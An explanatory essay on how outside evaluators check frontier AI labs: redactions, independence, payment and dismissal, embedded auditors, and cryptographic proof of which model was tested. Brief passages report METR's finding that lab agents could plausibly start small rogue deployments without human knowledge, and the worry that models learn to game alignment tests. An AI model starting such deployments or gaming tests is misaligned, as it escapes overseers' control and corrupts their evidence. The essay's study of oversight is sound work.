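Preventing misuse is the easiest reason for withholding evidence for an outsider to accept. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous no matter who read it, and the lab gains little from hiding it beyond avoiding embarrassment. Commercial sensitivity is a legitimate reason for a company, but it doesn't reassure the public much because a lab could use it to withhold nearly any inconvenient fact about its research.

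Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions on X as a way to avoid speeding up rivals, but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. His argument is consistent with Anthropic's public calls for slower progress. But the same redactions would protect Anthropic's lead even if it cared nothing about the overall pace of AI, and readers can't tell which motive was behind them.

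This reason also limits Cotra's argument. Details of how a lab monitors its models would mainly help rivals to be safer, while details of how AI speeds up its research could help them to speed up their own. The case for openness is therefore stronger for evidence about monitoring. Unfortunately, much of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration seems to be the kind that could help rivals go faster.

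Some readers think the report was worth the redactions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer, but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. If Anthropic had been forced to choose between publishing everything and giving no outside evaluators access, it might well have refused access. But this argument is weakened by the fact that only Anthropic knows how many redactions it would have given up before doing so.

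Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report on November 27. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was too sensitive to share with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

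Anthropic's agreement with METR adds a little support, because Anthropic has seen all the evidence and METR's estimate was less reassuring than Anthropic's own public wording in August. But the evidence has several plausible interpretations, so both could be wrong about it, and nobody else can examine it.

### Between secrecy and publication

Anthropic's reasons for withholding the evidence mostly apply to showing it to everyone at once. There are several other ways to let more people check METR's judgement.

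The easiest remedy is a better redaction summary. METR told readers what kinds of evidence were missing, but an evaluator could also give two estimates, one based only on the public evidence and one based on all of it. If these were 1.6 and 2.0, readers would know that the hidden evidence raised the estimate and roughly how much it mattered. If they were 1.9 and 2.0, the redactions would be much less troubling. METR did something similar in May, when it gave separate verdicts on Anthropic's evidence and on the conclusion. Publishing both estimates could reveal a little about the redacted evidence, but usually far less than publishing the evidence itself. Readers still couldn't check whether METR had interpreted that evidence well.

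A second evaluator with access to the withheld evidence could check the first one's conclusions. METR did this in October 2025, when it compared the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's own report and endorsed the redactions. Nobody has publicly done the same for METR's assessment. In the earlier example, a report from an evaluator with good judgement raised the insurer's confidence from 50% to 82%. If a second, equally good evaluator studied the same evidence and independently agreed, confidence would rise to 95%. If the second evaluator adopted the first one's view half the time, its agreement would raise confidence only to 88%. The second evaluator should therefore write down its conclusion before seeing the first one's.

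Anthropic already has other evaluators it might ask, though some would suit this task better than others. Its October announcement names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but one more small team bound by the same confidentiality rules as METR seems a modest risk compared with publication.

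Disclosure to governments would inform readers who can act on what they learn, and Byrne tried this next. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a reply sent the same day as White's refusal, Byrne (2026) pointed out that a case for withholding material from publication "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety.

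Byrne has the stronger argument. White's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers, but a committee that kept it confidential wouldn't give it to them. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, though White's letter doesn't mention them. The more serious difficulty is the committee's lack of expertise. If METR's researchers were uncertain what the evidence meant after eleven weeks and many conversations with the people who produced it, politicians would struggle to do better by reading the report. The committee would be wise to have technical specialists read it on its behalf, perhaps from AISI, which already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models.

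Governments can also compel disclosure. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would override the lab's choice of what to share. But if labs expected a committee to see every private report, they might write less down or invite fewer evaluators. A rule that gave officials the same access whether or not a lab had invited an evaluator would avoid punishing the labs that did.

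Delayed release suits commercial secrets best, because they lose their value as rivals catch up. If the value of a training secret halves every four months, only an eighth of it remains after a year. Delay works much less well for evidence about misuse, because a recipe for a weapon can stay dangerous for decades. It also helps little with urgent decisions. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, so evidence published after 12 months would describe models that were long out of date.

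Readers could still use old evidence to judge whether METR had interpreted it well. In November 2027, they could compare METR's conclusions about bottlenecks with the measurements behind them and with what happened next, then decide how far to trust its next report. An evaluator who expected that comparison would have a reason to be careful now. This would require the lab to agree to a release date before the evaluation began, and a third party to hold a sealed copy of the evidence so that neither side could alter it in the meantime.

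## Who pays, chooses and can dismiss the evaluator

An evaluator that expects outsiders to check its work has a reason to be careful, but it may have a stronger reason to please the lab if the lab chose it, pays it and can dismiss it. *Independence* consists of at least six powers that different parties can hold, though people often talk about it as something an evaluator either has or lacks.

| Power | What a lab that holds it can do |
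|---|---|
| Select the evaluator | Pick one whose methods tend to give friendly results |
| Pay | Reward a favourable report with more work |
| Grant access | Keep the evaluator away from the weakest parts of the system |
| Edit | Remove the most damaging facts |
| Publish | Keep the whole report private |
| End the engagement | Stop the work before it reaches a conclusion |

METR takes no money from labs, but when it assessed Sol in June 2026, OpenAI decided what METR could see and could block some of its conclusions. Conversely, a consultancy paid by a lab might have a contract that lets it publish anything. A lab that can end an engagement at will may never need to edit a report, because an evaluator worried about being dismissed will tone it down first.

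Control over access may be the hardest power to take away from a lab. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers, including every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three involved no company and covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

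### Choosing among honest raters

Bond investors have long relied on rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually chooses the agency and pays it. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In their model, a borrower can look at several ratings and publish only the best, so the published ratings are biased upward even though each agency is right on average, just as the best of several test runs overstates typical performance.

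The size of the bias depends on how much honest raters disagree, and they disagree more about complicated things. Suppose a system's true quality is 60. The table shows the average published score if the lab consults one, two or three honest evaluators and publishes the highest result:

| Typical error of each evaluator (standard deviation) | One evaluator | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
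| 2 points (a simple product) | 60 | 61.1 | 61.7 |
| 10 points (a complex one) | 60 | 65.6 | 68.5 |

A second opinion adds more than five points for the complex product but is hardly worth buying for the simple one. AI systems are at the complex end. METR's three estimates for Sol, for example, depended on the scoring rule, and another honest evaluator might have preferred a different rule.

More competition among evaluators makes this bias worse because the lab has more ratings to choose from. In Lizzeri's model, however, competition leads certifiers to reveal more. Both effects could occur in the same market, making each certificate more detailed but the published ones less representative.

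A buyer who knew that a lab had consulted three evaluators could subtract 8.5 points, and a registry that listed all three tests would help. But a lab can also read evaluators' past reports and hire only the one whose methods suit it. In that case, a registry would have no unpublished result to list.

### When the rated party pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by the economists Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, adds the possibility that raters shade the truth. An agency earns its fee only if the borrower likes the rating enough to buy it. If the agency inflates the rating and the borrower later defaults, the agency loses reputation and future business. Inflating therefore pays when

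fee > chance of exposure × value of lost business

Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 and would lose $5 million of future work if readers found out that it had passed a bad system. If the chance of exposure is 20%, passing a bad system costs the evaluator $1 million on average, which is more than the fee, so it stays honest. If the chance is 5%, the average loss is only $250,000, and a favourable report is more profitable.

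Bolton and his co-authors found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors take them at face value and during booms, when failures are less likely to expose the inflation. Both problems partly apply to AI evaluation. The failures that matter most are rare, so a lenient evaluator could go years without being exposed, and the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many buyers would be too trusting.

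Their remedy is for borrowers to pay before they see the rating, and for agencies to publish every rating they produce. In the example, the evaluator would keep its $500,000 whatever it found, but it might still hope for next year's contract. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI companies have a reason to keep those companies happy.

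### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change an auditor's incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid the private auditor who measured its emissions.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed several things together:

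- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee higher than plants usually paid.
- A separate team measured a random sample of the same emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned bonuses for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Out of 100 plants, 93 would pass, and at least 52 of those would be over the limit. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to about 56%, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the audit.

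Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. If false passes in the example fell by the same proportion, about 10 of the 59 offenders would still pass, and a plant that passed would have about a 20% chance of being over the limit. This is only a rough illustration, because the 80% covers several pollutants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' characters.

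In response, plants reduced emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical difference between plants), and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

The experiment can't show which change produced the results. Random assignment meant that a plant could no longer promise its auditor repeat business. The second measurements meant that a lazy or dishonest auditor might get caught. The higher fee may have let auditors afford to measure properly. The bonuses came only in the second year, which helps a little to separate their effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real. A central fund for AI evaluators might be a good idea, but the Gujarat experiment is not evidence that a fund would work without the other changes.

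Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI system. The law sets a numerical limit, the method is standard, and a second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar answer, so a large gap points to a bad auditor. For the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra sees no settled methods, and finds it hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test only means that training taught the model to game it. Two careful evaluators could reach very different answers. A bonus for accuracy would then reward agreement with whoever does the second check, and evaluators might all gradually adopt the most conventional method.

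Second checks would work better for narrow facts, such as whether a particular model version left flaws in 12 of 400 secret tasks, than for a judgement that "risk is low".

Two other differences limit how far the Gujarat findings apply to AI. First, the state regulator could punish plants, so the plants had a reason to clean up once the reports became truthful. A lab that gets a truthful but unfavourable report under a voluntary arrangement can carry on as before. Second, Gujarat's auditors were widely misreporting. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators do the same, so similar reforms may have less dishonesty to remove.

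### Four labs and a silent exit

METR's assessment of AI agents at four companies shows how the powers to pay, choose and dismiss an evaluator can be divided. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

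Each of the four labs gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each lab. Each lab then decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

The labs had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR soon accepted worse terms for Sol, under which OpenAI approved the text. As late as October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report on older terms that included a veto, so evaluators' rights have not improved steadily.

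The labs could still redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with labs affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

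Readers may have lost little from METR's choice, because any careful editor would cut a weak and marginal claim. The practice would matter more if evaluators cut weak claims only when they were unflattering to labs. Their reports would then be too favorable to labs, even if every sentence were true.

The term that should worry buyers most allowed a lab to withdraw from the pilot for any reason, without any announcement, until it approved the use of its confidential information. Four labs stayed, but readers can't know whether any others started and left.

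Suppose there are 12 labs, and four have serious problems with how they control their agents. An evaluator assesses six labs, including two of the bad ones. Both bad labs withdraw after seeing their private reports, so the public report names only the four good ones.

| | Labs that left | Labs never assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | 2 | 6 |
| Number that are bad | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that one is bad, if exits are public | 100% | 33% |
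| Chance that one is bad, if exits are silent | 50% | 50% |

If labs can exit silently, a buyer sees eight absent labs and can't tell which ones left. Half of the eight are bad, so the buyer should give each a 50% chance of being bad. This makes the two labs that left look much better than they should, and the six that the evaluator never assessed look worse. As in Dye's result, sellers with bad evidence hide among sellers with none, but here the evaluator also has the evidence and has agreed not to disclose it.

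Exits would also distort conclusions about the industry. If four labs' monitoring systems catch 90%, 85%, 80% and 45% of staged misbehaviour, the average is 75%. If the worst lab leaves, the average rises to 85%.

A lab may have an innocent reason to withdraw, such as a staff shortage. METR might also have had fewer participants without the option to withdraw, since nobody had tried such an exercise before. But the option can influence a report even if no lab uses it, because an evaluator who could lose a participant at any moment has to bargain more gently over redactions. Naming the participants before the work starts would be a simple improvement. Labs could still decline, but not after seeing their results. METR wants clearer standards for disclosure in future assessments, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

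### Evaluators move into the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged all leading labs to take in *embedded evaluators*. These are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea.

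Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, on September 18. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is in charge of testing models and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

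AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published the same day, sets out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Evaluators should not be owned by labs, do other significant business with them or receive any payment that depends on the findings. Besides the openness about methods, findings and disagreements mentioned earlier, the Forum asks labs to take in several evaluators and give them direct access to the board. Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions. Evaluators should also have as much access as the lab's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

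On October 15 Anthropic announced terms for METR, six of whose employees received company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access to internal tools is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require redactions, which *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) also mentions.

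The two arrangements meet different parts of the Forum's list:

| Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Financial independence | No fees, but free use of models | Anthropic pays |
| Several evaluators | Anthropic has named METR, SecureBio and Accenture | The same |
| Open publication, with limited redactions | No veto, but Anthropic can redact any non-public information | No reporting standard when the partnership began |
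| Protection from retaliation | Donors fund METR, but Anthropic controls its access | Anthropic controls both fees and access |
| Access like that of privileged staff | Close to Anthropic's own risk team | Comparable to an employee's |

Accenture probably fails the condition about other business. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, so a damaging report could hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell. But Accenture has yearly revenue of about $70 billion, so it could lose Anthropic as a client without much difficulty, unlike a start-up that earned half its income from one lab.

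METR's terms fall short most clearly on redaction. The Forum would allow labs to remove material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's redaction rights during the November assessment were wider, covering any non-public information.

### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended the idea of outside auditors to six companies, but left the companies in control. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the agreement as a decision to continue self-regulation. President Trump described it in similar terms, telling reporters, "They're going to be policing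 each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on some dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

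The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hires its own auditor still chooses the firm and probably pays it. It could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm on December 31. Buyers will learn more from an auditor's terms of engagement than from knowing that a company has an auditor.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Amodei's essay named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that it is not and makes four main complaints.

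METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties. METR is also much smaller than the lab it evaluates, with about 35 employees when Anthropic had thousands. It refuses money from labs but accepts free tokens (the units in which labs sell the use of their models), which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also says that some of METR's grant money can be traced to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot withdraw its supervisor's access.

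METR confirms parts of this. It says it uses "significant free tokens" from labs. It also says it has never taken funding from AI companies, can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, and discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. METR did not ask to be compared with bank supervisors. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

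The usual defence is that few people could do the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has trained large models knows where problems are easy to miss. As an example of how close-knit the community is, Curi notes that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended.

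The scarcity of evaluators is a good reason to use METR, but it doesn't make METR's conflicts of interest harmless. METR's record is better evidence of its independence. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish the *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, or to suggest, as METR did in November, that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold. Curi also notes complaints about evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI catastrophe. People who make that complaint presumably fear the opposite bias, that METR will exaggerate danger.

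Gyges considers revocable access the least important of the objections, but for buyers it may be the most important. An accounting firm with no friends at Anthropic would face the same threat of losing access. Recusal rules can deal with friendships and more money can deal with staffing, but the lab would still control a new evaluator's access.

A buyer can approach the dispute by asking how much to be reassured when an embedded evaluator reports no serious problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab is hiding one. If the evaluator would have found and published it 90% of the time, a report of no problem lowers that chance to about 2%. If staffing, tact and fear of dismissal reduce the 90% to 50%, the chance falls only to 11%. The weaker evaluator is still useful, but a buyer who trusts it like a bank supervisor, and so assumes the 90% figure, will underestimate the remaining risk by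 a factor of more than four.

### Random assignment, pooled funding and government evaluators

Each of the main proposals for reform takes a different power away from the lab.

| Remedy | What the lab loses | What the lab can still do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The choice of evaluator | Limit access, redact, end the work | Few qualified evaluators |
| Pooled funding | Control over the evaluator's income | Limit access, and leave a voluntary pool | Someone has to run the pool |
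| Government evaluators | Choice and payment, and control over access if the law compels it | Contest the findings, or lobby | Skilled staff, political pressure |

Random assignment prevents ratings shopping. In the earlier example, the lenient evaluator passed 60% of bad systems and the strict one passed 10%, and both passed 95% of good ones. A lab that can choose will hire the lenient one, so a pass raises a buyer's confidence that the system is good only from 50% to 61%. If a coin toss picks the evaluator, bad systems pass 35% of the time on average and a pass raises confidence to 73%. If the report also names the evaluator and buyers know its reputation, they can judge the system more accurately still. Over time, the lenient evaluator would also lose its business reason to be lenient.

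A lottery is difficult to run because it needs several qualified evaluators. An expert in biological weapons can't replace an expert in AI research, and an evaluator who already knows a lab's systems may find more than a newcomer. As a compromise, the lab could keep its main evaluator, and a second team, chosen at random, could re-check a sample of the work. This would preserve one of the more promising parts of the Gujarat experiment and take much less of the second team's time than a full evaluation.

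Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding to paying Accenture directly. If the six signatories of the accord each put $20 million a year into a fund whose managers answered to none of them, a lab that disliked a report could not cut its author's pay. It could still threaten to leave the fund and take a sixth of the money with it, so a levy required by law would be safer than a voluntary pool. METR's use of many donors works a little like a pool, and Gyges's complaints about it show that people will still ask where the money came from. Neither a levy nor donations would give an evaluator access to a lab.

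Only governments can force labs to give access, though not every government evaluator has that power. Britain's AISI has public money and skilled staff but could not test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. The EU's AI Office has legal powers but a small evaluation unit. Thurnherr and colleagues list independence, security and access to classified information as advantages of public bodies, and cost as a drawback. They also cite research on nine auditing regimes, in which government bodies or their appointees tended to take a larger role where risks were high and information was sensitive. Both conditions apply to AI. But a government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a finding that its leading company should slow down.

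Legal audit requirements can also have little effect. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behaved. CDT warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

A more modest reform would let labs keep the power to dismiss evaluators but require them to disclose when they use it. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must announce an auditor's dismissal or resignation within four business days. They must also describe any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the departing auditor writes a letter confirming or disputing their description. A similar rule for AI labs would require them to announce the start and end of each evaluator's engagement. A lab could still dismiss an evaluator who had found something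 serious, but its buyers and insurers would know within a week and could ask the evaluator why.

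## Technical proof of what was tested

Even an evaluator that no lab can influence tests one copy of a model, while the buyer uses another, usually on computers that the lab or a reseller controls. The software firm considering Sol would send requests and get answers over the internet, without access to the model file. A fingerprint in a registry identifies the version that the evaluator tested, but without the file the firm can't check that it is using the same version.

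The served model could differ from the one tested for several reasons. A provider may *quantise* it, storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. A routing service, which forwards customers' requests to various providers, may send some to a cheaper model. An attacker may tamper with the answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a lab may also have a reason to swap models after the test, because the version that does best in an evaluation may not be the one that sells best.

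### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

The cheapest check is to send the same prompts to the served model and to a trusted copy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models give different answers, and a single pair of answers proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore collected many answers from each. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word), and then calculated

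distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the served answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

where each similarity is an average. Suppose two 50-token answers to the same prompt match at 12 positions on average if they come from the same source, but at only 9 if they come from different ones. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical models it would be close to zero. To see whether 6 could be luck, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance that large, the tester concludes that the models differ.

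In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected alterations such as quantisation at a median rate of 77.4%. It always detected when an unrelated model had replaced the original, but detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about 75% of the time.

Gao and her co-authors then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the models Meta had released. If all 31 had been faithful, the test, with its false-alarm rate of 5%, would have flagged only one or two. Some services were further from the original than a different model would have been. Altered models are a concern for evaluators as well as buyers, because projects such as HELM test some models through outside services and may publish scores for an altered version.

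A difference doesn't prove that a provider cheated, because providers choose how much randomness to allow and may add instructions of their own, usually without documenting either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances even between copies of the same model at reputable providers, so some of the 11 may have been honest. It also found the test much weaker than the simulations suggested. On smaller models, the test's detection rate for quantisation was usually about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

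### Providers that cheat only some of the time

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it replaces a share *ρ* of the answers, the expected distance falls to *ρ*² times its value under full replacement. In the example above, replacing 20% of answers cuts the distance from 6 to 0.24, and replacing 10% cuts it to 0.06. This explains why *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found the test no better than chance when 20% of answers were replaced.

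Testers can do better by looking for individual answers that seem out of place. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts for the provider's apparent level of randomness, which affects all the answers, and then counts those that are still very surprising. The provider fails if it gives more of these than honest set-ups normally produce.

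On 26 apparently honest services, the method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. Its success at catching a provider that replaced 10% of answers depended on the substitute. The table gives its results for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and ordinary settings:

| Substitute for 10% of answers | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% |
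| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 99% |
| The previous release, served by an outside provider | 69% |
| The previous release, served by the developer | 0% |

In the last case, doubling the number of requests didn't help. A buyer might start with a 10% suspicion that a provider is mixing in the previous release. A clean result could lower that to about 3% if the method catches 69% of such cases, but shouldn't lower it at all if the method catches none. Still, *API-TAIL* improves on two older tests, which never caught 10% substitution in the experiments with short answers when adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest set-ups.

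The number of requests a tester needs grows quickly as cheating becomes rarer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the formula

m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

where *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and *δ* is the acceptable chance of missing it. If *q* is 30% and *δ* is 5%, the tester needs about 100 requests to catch 10% substitution and about 1,000 to catch 1%. These numbers are enough to expect at least one telltale answer. If honest answers sometimes look suspicious too, the tester needs more.

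A provider could also recognise a test and answer it with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary use. A customer can write these more easily than an evaluator whose questions about pathogens or break-ins stand out.

The larger obstacle for the software firm is that *API-TAIL* needs a copy of the advertised model, and OpenAI doesn't release Sol. To get around this, the evaluator could save a few hundred answers during its test as a reference. Gao's method can compare a service with its own earlier answers, so the firm or the evaluator could repeat the prompts each month. The comparison might not cost much, since *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-token answers, using the choices they consistently favour when asked to pick at random. But a match in any of these tests means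 only that the tester found no difference.

### Committing to a model and a test

Cryptography can provide stronger evidence of what was tested. Suppose a lab has a secret coding model, an evaluator has 500 secret tasks, and the evaluator reports that the model left a serious security flaw in 13 of them. A firm relying on the report wants to know that the lab didn't change the model, that the evaluator didn't change the tasks, and that the model the firm now uses is the one that was tested.

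The lab and the evaluator can each begin with a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. Before the test, the lab combines the model file with a long random number, runs both through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the model, and the lab can't find another model that gives the same code. The evaluator does the same with its tasks. If it commits to each task separately, it can later reveal a few and let anyone confirm that they were in the original set.

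The commitments prove to anyone who later sees the files that neither party has changed them, but not that the committed model was the one tested. The lab could commit to one model and connect the evaluator to another, and the firm would see only two valid codes and a score. The firm needs an *attestation*, a technical proof that a stated program or model ran and gave a stated result. Attestations can rely on mathematics or on trusted hardware.

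### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Running a language model takes a long series of simple arithmetic steps. In simplified form, the lab turns the record of those steps into a mathematical curve and commits to it. Two different curves of degree 1,000 can meet at most 1,000 times. If the checker compares the lab's curve with a correct one at a point chosen at random from a trillion, a false record has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Real systems let the checker make this comparison without knowing the correct curve or seeing the model.

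*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) proposed using such proofs for evaluations. The method shows that a model with fixed, secret weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) achieved a stated score on public test questions. In the running example, the lab could prove to the firm that the committed model wrote all 500 answers. The evaluator would still have to find the security flaws in them, unless the proof also covered the grading program.

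The main drawback of such proofs has been speed. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best ones for language models as thousands of times slower than running the model, and impractical for large models.

That changed considerably in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. A provider publishes a commitment to its weights and can then prove that those weights produced a particular reply. Anthropic tested it on Meta's public Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights), using one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives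 these measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to commit to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds, without a graphics chip |
| Chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

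Proving takes less computation partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the computation needed depends on those. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At full speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens, but it reaches that speed only when it handles many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes and that a single request runs at only 17 tokens a second.

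Speeds from different systems are hard to compare. In the summer of 2026, the Attestable project announced 53 tokens a second on an H100 for a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, but with a much longer text of 16,000 tokens. Outsiders can repeat FlashProve's measurements because Anthropic has published the code, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* noted that, as of August 12, they had no way to repeat Attestable's.

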